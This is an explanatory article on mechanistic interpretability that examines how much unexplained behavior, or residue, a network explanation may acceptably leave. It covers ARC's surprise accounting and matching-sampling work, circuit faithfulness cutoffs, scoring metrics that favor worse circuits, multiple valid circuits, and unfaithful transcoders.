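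The most direct way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on every sequence, which gives the exact figure but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Understanding the network makes a shorter proof possible. Because an attention head outputs a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could prove that if the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on sequences that mix them. This leaves far fewer sequences to check. They also knew that the order of the numbers matters little, so they could assume the worst order without greatly lowering the accuracy they could prove.

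The head attends from the last position in the sequence, but the attention it gives a number depends on that number's size and hardly at all on the last number. This lets the researchers shorten the proofs further by grouping all sufficiently small numbers and assuming that the head copies the most harmful one.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
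| Check simple sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also group small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The unexplained dimensions are the numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behavior fully, if the explanation is right about the rest. A proof that treats the network as a black box leaves about a billion of them. The proof from simple sequences leaves about 16,000 and is about 4 million times shorter.

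Gross and colleagues use what they call pessimal ablation, the opposite of Li and Janson's optimal ablation. It gives the unexplained parts the values that reduce accuracy most, so the proven accuracy holds whatever those parts do. The closer the proven accuracy is to the actual accuracy, the better the explanation. In some of the shorter proofs, they replaced the attention scores with a single pattern based on the size of the numbers. The proven accuracy tended to be higher in networks where this pattern fit better, even though the proofs were equally long. In the clearest case, the quality of the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in proven accuracy.

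Many small, unstructured errors can make such a proof useless. Suppose 10,000 errors each add or subtract 0.001 from a logit difference of 3. If their signs are random, they usually add up to about √10,000 × 0.001, or 0.1, so the network still gives the right answer. But a proof has to allow for every error lowering the logit difference, which would reduce it by 10 and reverse the answer.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention scores, which come from multiplying several matrices. Approximating the product with a single pattern caused only a small error. When they approximated each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting proof gave no useful guarantee. They speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't accumulate. A low proven accuracy can therefore mean either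 that the explanation is missing a mechanism or that the remaining errors have no structure to discover.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concludes that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. Proving that something has no structure is hard. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although this is the obvious estimate if the digits are treated as random. ARC proposes heuristic explanations, which assume there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. Researchers revise these explanations when they find more structure. For the network that picks the largest of four numbers, this approach gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proven limits were.

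### Counting bits of surprise

ARC also proposes a way to score heuristic explanations, called surprise accounting. The surprise of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin that lands heads is worth one bit. The score is

total surprise = bits to state the explanation + bits of surprise remaining

An explanation's length in bits measures how much of its detail could have been otherwise. The residue is the surprise left in the model's behavior given that explanation, also measured in bits. Adding a detail is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the residue by more bits than it adds to the explanation.

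ARC illustrates the method with a logic circuit that has eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. Its top and bottom halves each combine all eight inputs through seven AND or OR gates, with NOT gates on some connections, and one last gate joins the halves. The arrangement looks random, but the output is TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely, so each of the 256 outputs carries one bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits. An explanation can start with the last gate, which is an OR. Stating this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR of two random values is TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise falls to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

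The NOT gates also follow a pattern. At the eight places where inputs enter, a NOT gate appears in exactly one of the two halves, and at the seven later places it appears in both or in neither. Stating this pattern takes 15 bits, one for each pair of places. If the AND and OR gates were still random, the two halves would disagree slightly more often than chance. Both would be FALSE 21.9% of the time instead of 25%, which raises the probability of a TRUE output to 78.1%.

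The last pattern is that each AND gate in the top half is paired with an OR gate in the bottom half, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so this takes another 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (A AND B) is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B), so the bottom half is the negation of the top half. One half is therefore always TRUE, and so is the output.

| Explanation so far | Bits to state it | Surprise remaining | Total |
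|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates do too | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates lowers the total by only 0.08 bits. Someone who stopped there could easily have mistaken the 91 bits left for an irreducible remainder, but 7 more bits of explanation were enough to remove them all.

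ARC judges whether a better explanation exists by comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior. Picking one design out of 1,024, for example, takes 10 bits of optimization. ARC had built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and then adding a negated copy, so barring coincidence there was no further pattern to find. When the total surprise matches the optimization, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

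ARC's *AlgZoo*, a January 2026 collection of tiny trained networks, counts a network as fully understood when its explanation takes as many bits as the optimization that training had to supply. The smallest network the post analyzes has 10 weights and finds the smaller of two numbers, with about one error in 13,000. Its explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons between coefficients, and 22 for the fact that two pairs of coefficients are almost equal. ARC considers it plausible that training also had to supply about 40 bits of optimization to get those values right.

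A network with 432 weights, which finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, was much harder to explain. The researchers worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons compute, such as the largest number so far. Using the same idea, they built a network by hand that is 99% accurate, but they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade one. They also had not accounted for the errors in their approximations. ARC calls the explanation incomplete, but nobody yet knows how much of the rest has a compact description. If each weight is 32 bits, training can have supplied at most 13,824 bits of optimization, so an explanation that needs more than that would not count as full understanding.

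### Random remainders and the choice of language

Under surprise accounting, an explanation can be good enough even if some surprise remains. If ARC's logic circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, the best available explanation would probably treat its output as random, and the surprise would remain. Similarly, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of memorized facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

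ARC's overview of its research connects this distinction to two measures of complexity from computer science. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A random string has high Kolmogorov complexity, although the word "random" captures everything important about it. Sophistication measures only the string's structure, and is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is a typical member. The remaining bits pick out the string from that set and look random. In these terms, residue is irreducible when it contains only such bits.

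The main objection to surprise accounting is that the number of bits depends on the language of the explanation. Stating that a gate is an OR takes 1 bit only because ARC assumed that every gate is either an AND or an OR. With four equally likely kinds of gate, each of the eight statements about gates would take 2 bits, and the final total for the same circuit would be 31 instead of 23. A language with a single word for "a circuit and its negation" would make the total much lower.

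The standard answer to part of the objection is that translating between two general-purpose programming languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, however long the description is. The choice of language therefore matters less for a network with billions of weights, but the fixed number can easily exceed 23 bits. Comparing two explanations in the same language is safer than interpreting either total on its own, although another language could still reverse a close ranking. In the overview, an ARC researcher acknowledges that the center has no complete list of the types of structure and no good way of encoding them.

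### Competing with random sampling

ARC has since put more emphasis on a test that does not involve counting bits. ARC's *Competing with sampling* asks how accurately a computer can estimate a network's average output with the help of an explanation. The standard of comparison is to run the network on m random inputs and average the results, which has an expected squared error of

variance of the output / m

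ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that can be used to do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. The explanation does not have to be understandable to people, so the principle allows a far broader range of explanations than most interpretability research does.

The estimate also has to be mechanistic: it must follow from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose the known structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate changes only the 100 tested cases and leaves all the others at 0. If the network always outputs 1, this estimate will be badly wrong, and correcting it requires finding the structure that produces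 those outputs.

An explanation could cheat by including the answer. ARC therefore requires accurate estimates for a whole range of randomly chosen questions about the network.

If the estimate is still worse than sampling, ARC concludes that the explanation is missing some structure. *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference between structure and chance with an example. Suppose a function of 100 bits outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs, when a simple calculation suggests 50%. With 2¹⁰⁰ independent inputs, luck could not produce such a large gap, so something must cause it. Perhaps only the first 10 bits matter, which leaves 1,024 distinct cases. For 1,024 coin flips, the standard deviation is about 1.6 percentage points, so 49% heads is unremarkable. The explanation should then include the fact that only ten bits matter, but the 49% itself has no further explanation and can only be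 found by checking the cases.

The same example shows why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. With enough time to check 512 of the 1,024 cases, a mechanistic estimate would only slightly beat a random sample. The advantage can be much larger when a network has more structure. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate it. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each one separately, with about 3 million runs in all.

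The principle has had its clearest success with random, untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) approximate the distribution of the signals at each layer from the distribution at the layer before. They track averages, correlations between pairs of neurons and, for more precision, relationships among larger groups. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was larger for rarer outputs, which tests on random inputs are most likely to miss.

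Random networks have no learned mechanisms, so the result mainly supports the assumption that errors without structure can be averaged instead of bounded. Trained networks are harder, and in January 2026 ARC wrote that matching sampling on the network with 432 weights would be a major research breakthrough. The overview's author acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand even one nontrivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

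### A worked example

Suppose a circuit in GPT-2 small contains 36 of the 144 attention heads, and researchers will accept a circuit of at most 40. They test it on 2,000 prompts, replacing the signals from the other heads with resampled ones. The circuit's answer differs from the full network's on 240 prompts, so the residue is 12% of prompts. The researchers first check whether any of the residue is noise or artifacts, to avoid wasting time searching for mechanisms behind them. They don't need to test whether the residue affects behavior, since it consists of prompts on which the answers differ.

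| Step | Result | Prompts still unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network again | Its own answer changes on 10 of the prompts, where two answers were almost tied | 230 |
| Use average signals instead of resampled ones | 70 mismatches disappear and no new ones appear | 160 |
| Look for a pattern in the prompts | 90 contain a title such as "Dr.", and adding two heads that respond to titles corrects 80 of these | 80 |
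| Try every pair of the other 106 heads | The pair that did best on separate prompts corrects none of the 80 | 80 |
| Search for prompts that cause mismatches | The new mismatches have nothing obvious in common | 80 |

The original 12% therefore consists of 0.5% noise, 3.5% that is probably an artifact, 4% from a missing mechanism and 4% that remains unexplained. The researchers could try all 5,565 pairs of other heads, so they have good evidence that adding any two heads to their 38 would not noticeably improve the circuit. Their evidence about 40-head circuits in general is weaker, because a very different selection might work. They can call the last 4% provisionally irreducible for circuits of up to 40 whole heads. If they later accept larger circuits, or explanations that divide heads into smaller parts, they will have to test it again.

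## How much an accepted explanation may leave

Researchers can't determine from a score alone how much unexplained behavior is acceptable. To present a circuit as an explanation, they have to stop adding parts at some point, and most stop once the circuit reaches a minimum score.

### Cutoffs in use

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for the circuits that four language models use to predict whether a person or a thing comes next. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, such as "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for a thing, such as "storm". In each model, they accepted the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%.

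The researchers took the 85% threshold from *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, which aimed for circuits that contain 1–2% of a network's connections and recover at least 85% of its performance. That paper gives no argument for either figure. The two aims can also conflict. Of the four models, only Qwen 3 4B reached 85% with fewer than 2% of its connections. The others needed 7–13%, and the researchers accepted the larger circuits.

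Punzo and colleagues checked that their circuits weren't arbitrary. Random circuits of the same size scored at least 85 percentage points lower, and repeated searches with different prompts found mostly the same connections. But these checks would support a cutoff of 80% or 90% just as well. The unexplained remainder also covers less behavior than it seems to, because the researchers first discarded every sentence pair that a model handled wrongly, more than half of the total.

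Other cutoffs vary widely. *GKnow* (2026), a study of how models process gender, accepts circuits that recover 80% of performance. In that study, a circuit found on one task scored higher on a second task than the circuit found on the second task itself, so a circuit that passes the cutoff is not necessarily the best available. *The Validation Gap* (2025), which examines how models compute and check arithmetic, requires a faithfulness between 99% and 101%.

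An upper limit is useful because a circuit can pass a minimum score by overshooting. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models learn invented labels from examples in a prompt and found about two dozen attention heads that counteract whichever label came last. Removing these heads nearly tripled the model's average preference for the correct label, so a circuit without them could easily exceed 85% while omitting a real mechanism. The two-sided rule also has a weakness, because the search in *The Validation Gap* adds 20 connections at a time and stops as soon as the average score lands in the permitted range, even if the next 20 would push it out again.

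Researchers can instead fix the size of the circuit and report the resulting score. Rai and colleagues fixed it at 5% of a network's connections. Circuits found by edge attribution patching with integrated gradients had a median faithfulness of 0.90 on the prompts used to find them. With an older version of the method, 17 of 59 circuits scored below 0.3. If the researchers had required a minimum score instead, these failures would have shown up only as larger circuits.

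The choice of cutoff can reverse a comparison. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained two versions of GPT-2 small on the same additional text. One, the robust version, also learned to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its input signals. The table shows how many connections each version needed on the indirect-object task.

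| Faithfulness required | Standard version | Robust version |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At a 70% cutoff, the standard version seems to have the simpler mechanism. At 85% the two are tied, at least among the sizes tested, and at 95% the robust version needs only an eighth as many connections as the standard one. Elimadi therefore reports results at several cutoffs and doesn't count anything below 85% as a circuit.

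### The case for leaving almost nothing

Some researchers want explanations to leave as little model behavior unexplained as possible. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) describes the goal as "to fully understand how neural networks work", through circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful. One of Gao's reasons is that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on.

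The strongest argument for this position concerns rare behavior. Ordinary testing would reveal anything harmful that a model did often, so the harmful behavior that testing misses is likely to be rare. An explanation can omit such behavior with almost no effect on its average score. The unexplained part is therefore the first place to look for the behavior that people most want to know about.

Studying a component only on a narrow task can also miss what it does elsewhere. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* notes that a component can have different functions on different kinds of input, so it tries to explain individual weights across all the text a model trained on, whereas most circuit studies explain them on one task.

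The best argument against requiring a nearly complete explanation is that explaining the last few percentage points can take away more understanding than it adds. In Elimadi's standard model, getting from 90% to 95% took 12,000 more connections, which brought the circuit to about half of the network, too large for anyone to follow. Some of the remainder may also have no compact description. If so, requiring a remainder near zero rules out every explanation that a person could use.

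Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once hoped to reverse-engineer models fully but has since settled for less. According to the summary of Robert Wiblin's 2025 interview with Nanda, detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, as long as other techniques fill the gaps. Taken literally, these figures mean researchers would miss 19% of the occasions on which a model uses a concept (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). That may be tolerable if the missed concepts vary from one occasion to the next, but it is much worse if researchers always miss the same ones.

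### The case for letting the purpose decide

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now tries to solve specific safety problems and measures its progress on proxy tasks that stand in for them. It also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and developing more complex ones only when these fail.

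On this view, how much an explanation leaves unexplained matters only through its effect on the task. An explanation is good enough if, and only if, it lets researchers predict or control the model better than simpler methods do, whether it leaves 1% or 40% of the behavior unexplained.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over one method for locating concepts in a network. Critics argued that the method's interventions could activate pathways the network doesn't normally use, in which case the resulting explanation would misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied that the explanation still allowed them to predict and manipulate the network's behavior. Both claims can be true, so the disagreement was partly about what an explanation is for.

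The main difficulty is that nobody can list all the purposes in advance. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. A more immediate difficulty is that safety problems may arise under conditions researchers didn't think of when they designed the proxy task used to test an explanation.

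The two camps may learn from each other. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both, agrees with the pragmatists that research must start from actual behavior and data, but concludes that each side misses something important.

### The case for leaving detail out

Philosophers of science disagree about whether more detail makes a mechanistic explanation better. Some treat a complete description as the ideal and every omission as a concession to human limits. Others argue that leaving out whatever makes no difference to the behavior improves an explanation, because the omission shows what matters. A common middle position is that more detail helps only if it is relevant to the question.

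A complete list of a network's weights leaves nothing unexplained but gives no understanding, so more detail isn't always better. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) connects understanding with compression. An explanation uses regularities to describe many observations briefly, so it has to leave things out. Compression alone isn't enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

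Researchers can dismiss any failure of an explanation as irrelevant detail. To guard against this, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require what they call explanatory faithfulness. At each layer, the explanation's intermediate results must closely match the network's internal signals on a stated range of inputs. An explanation may therefore simplify the network's steps but may not replace them with different ones. The requirement doesn't cover inputs outside the stated range, and it may be too strict for some networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a network may have memorized some answers or may rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. They conjecture that people can understand the algorithms behind a network's more general abilities.

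### One mismatch in a hundred

Suppose a circuit gives the same answer as its network on 9,900 of 10,000 prompts, and 100 of the prompts belong to one rare kind, such as requests that contain a particular code word. The 100 disagreements could be scattered across all kinds of prompts, or they could be exactly the 100 prompts of the rare kind. Agreement is 99% in both cases.

| Where the 100 mismatches are | Among 9,900 common prompts | Among 100 rare prompts |
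|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 99 mismatches (1%) | 1 mismatch (1%) |
| All in the rare kind | None | 100 mismatches (100%) |

Someone who wants almost nothing left unexplained would accept neither result yet, because even evenly spread mismatches could have a cause that matters elsewhere. A pragmatist would judge each circuit by its intended use. Both circuits are good enough for predicting the network's average accuracy, but the one in the second row is useless for predicting what the code word does.

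Someone who sees explanation as compression would treat the two results differently, whatever the purpose. If the mismatches have no pattern, listing the 100 exceptional prompts takes about 800 bits, and we learn nothing from the list. If those prompts all contain the code word, a single rule covers them in far fewer bits, and a good explanation should include that rule because it is a regularity. On this view, an explanation may leave out 1% of the behavior only when that 1% has no pattern.

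A random sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none of the rare kind, in which case the circuit in the second row would score 100%. Testing 100 prompts of each kind would reveal the difference, but researchers would first have to suspect that the code word mattered.

On the indirect-object task, for example, GPT-2 small gives the right name about 99.3% of the time, so a rule that always gives the right name would leave only the model's mistakes unexplained. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites earlier tests in which the published circuit for this task failed systematically on certain types of ordinary input, so the circuit's errors aren't spread evenly either.

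### When the better score goes to the worse circuit

A small residue is weak evidence if the score can prefer the wrong circuit. Geng and colleagues investigated this by scoring each circuit twice, on separate sets of 100 prompts. The first score was the KL divergence between the circuit's and the network's probabilities. The second was how often the circuit gave the network's answer when signals from other prompts replaced everything outside it. (For the task of completing a range of years, they instead counted how often the circuit gave a valid later year.)

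They then compared pairs of circuits of equal size from the same search method. The table shows how often the circuit with the worse answers scored better on KL divergence, for each choice of replacement signals used to calculate it. The figures in brackets are the average losses, in percentage points, from choosing the worse circuit in those pairs.

| Search method | Signals from other prompts | Average signals | Zeros |
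|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The losses in the first column are small enough that some of these reversals could be chance. With 100 test prompts and three sets of replacement signals for each, one percentage point is about three answers out of 300. The losses with zeros can be much larger. Other metrics don't solve the problem, because the KL divergence, the logit difference and the difference in probability all three rated the worse circuit as better in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons.

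The search methods are not the only source of the problem. Geng and colleagues also created circuits by swapping some of the connections in published circuits for others. With replacement signals taken from other prompts, KL divergence ranked the worse circuit higher in 4–8% of these pairs of circuits. With zeros as the replacement, it did so in 53% of the pairs for the later-year task, and the circuit it ranked higher did 25.5 percentage points worse on average.

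Geng and colleagues suggest that the replacement signals cause the problem by changing what the circuit's own parts compute. A circuit may then score well because it tolerates the unusual input, even if it poorly describes what the network normally does.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs in which the worse circuit scored better on KL divergence on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the signals outside them to their values in the intact network. For each pair, they tried up to 50 combinations of restored signals on one set of prompts and checked the successful ones on the other set. This reversed the wrong ranking in 96 of the 100 pairs.

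The number is less conclusive than it sounds, because the researchers selected the pairs and had many attempts at each. Some attempts also restored 80% of the eligible groups of signals, which brings both circuits much closer to the full network. The smallest restorations are better evidence, since restoring about 5% of the groups, typically a single group of 17 connections, was enough in 60 pairs. Geng and colleagues don't propose restoration as a new way to score circuits, because the restored signals may supply information that a circuit couldn't compute itself.

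### Many explanations for one behavior

Even an explanation that accounts for all of a model's behavior may not be the only one that does. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit allowed about 536 different interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

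They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that matched their steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Many of these explanations contradict one another about what the network computes or where, but standard tests can't distinguish between them. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

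In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that identifies indirect objects, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing connections. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, about twice as many as two random selections of those sizes would share. Each circuit chose the right name on every prompt. When the researchers removed either one, the rest of the network did no better than guessing. They conclude that a circuit is one of many valid accounts of a task, rather than the only mechanism behind it.

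One reason to be cautious about this result is that Chen and colleagues scored the circuits against the correct name, not the network's own answers. Another is that their search optimized each circuit to do the task with all other signals set to zero, so it may have assembled working circuits from parts that the network doesn't normally use together.

Another interpretation, from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, is that different circuits may be different samples of the same mechanism. The researchers had Pythia models copy a word that followed an earlier sequence, and varied how common the words were. Searches on rare and common words found different connections, and the circuits for rare words were larger. But the connections specific to one group of words also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits'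 performance. Internal signals from one group also worked when the researchers substituted them for another group's signals.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The tests detected the difference, but they could still have missed effects of up to about 1–3 percentage points.

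This answer works well where circuits differ mainly because the search had to choose among interchangeable connections. It doesn't cover the XOR network, where the explanations involve different algorithms. It also doesn't settle whether Chen and colleagues' two circuits, which have almost no shared core, express one mechanism. To find out, researchers would have to test whether signals from one circuit can replace the corresponding signals in the other.

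### Right outputs from the wrong computation

Replacement models raise the same worry, because a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output while computing it differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small example. The original layer computes the absolute value of each number in a list separately. Most of the training inputs were random, but 5% were the same list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere.

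The transcoder learned a feature that responds to that one list and outputs it whole. The original layer has no such feature. The feature helped the transcoder because its training rewarded using few features at a time, and with it the repeated list needs one feature instead of three.

The difference shows up when the input changes slightly. Suppose the strength of the special feature is the sum of the first three numbers minus 2. On the repeated list its strength is 1, so it correctly outputs 1, 1, 1. If the first number falls to 0.9, the original layer returns 0.9, 1, 1. The special feature alone would return 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, because it gives all three outputs the same value, while the layer handles each number separately.

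As a possible remedy, Olah suggests training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian as well as its output. The Jacobian records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, so the false connection between the three numbers would show up in it. In the toy model, this removed the special feature, although some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary. Large models also spread each concept over many neurons, which probably adds interference to their Jacobians that a transcoder shouldn't copy.

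*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in a toy model whose true computation was known. A cross-layer transcoder can rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations with the same output. In Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer network, the cross-layer transcoder had a better replacement score mainly because its paths were shorter. Given the toy result, that score can't establish that the shorter paths match the network's own computation, though they may.

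Pruning can cause similar trouble in networks designed to be easy to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned the parts a task didn't need. The remaining circuits often contained neurons and connections with a straightforward meaning.

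A later replication confirmed that weight-sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but it also raised doubts about the pruning. In one test, the researcher pruned a network for a nonsense task: outputting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". If pruning only uncovers behavior that the network already has, it shouldn't have found a circuit for the nonsense task.

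Another test used sentences with two names, in which the first name determines whether "him" or "her" should follow. The sentences used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full network still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must have relied mainly on the first name. But many of the 77 circuits that passed the pruning test gave the right pronoun a probability near zero. They left little unexplained on the original sentences because they used a different rule that gave the same answers there.

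These results aren't evidence against weight-sparse training itself. The replication also replaced the omitted signals with zeros, while Gao and colleagues had used averages, which might give larger but more faithful circuits. One proposed improvement is to ablate only some of the omitted parts at a time, chosen either at random or to make the circuit fail. A circuit then can't rely on one particular set of missing signals cancelling out.

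### What to report about a residue

A useful report states the quantity the residue is a share of, the baseline, the floor, the ceiling, how the residue is spread across inputs, and which further tests the explanation has passed. The definition of the quantity should specify the ablation method and exactly what the circuit keeps. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, instead of only the selected ones, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

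Published results would fill in most of such a report for the indirect-object circuit. The version Geng and colleagues tested has 963 connections and matched GPT-2 small 99% of the time.

| Item | Published indirect-object circuit |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of answers that match the network's, with signals from other prompts replacing everything outside the circuit: 99%, for a residue of 1% of answers |
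| Baseline | None subtracted, so zero means that no answers match |
| Floor | 48% for circuits with three quarters of the connections replaced, but about 99% for a simple rule based on word order |
| Ceiling | Between 99% and 100% for circuits of this size |
| Spread across inputs | About 3 mismatches in 300 runs, all with the two names in the same order; under mean ablation, the circuit missed most of the network's mistakes |
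| Further tests | Failed the statistical tests of equivalence, independence and minimality |

The last two rows draw on studies that tested slightly different versions of the circuit, so the table only roughly shows what one careful study could report.

The most surprising entry is the floor of about 99%. Geng and colleagues used prompts in which the correct name always comes first, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A rule that always picks the first name would be right every time, so it would match the network on about 99% of these prompts without checking which name occurs twice. The circuit can hardly score higher than that, so its score is little evidence that it does anything more. If half of the prompts began with "When John and Mary" instead, the same rule would match only about half of the network's answers, and 99% agreement would be much better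 evidence for the circuit.
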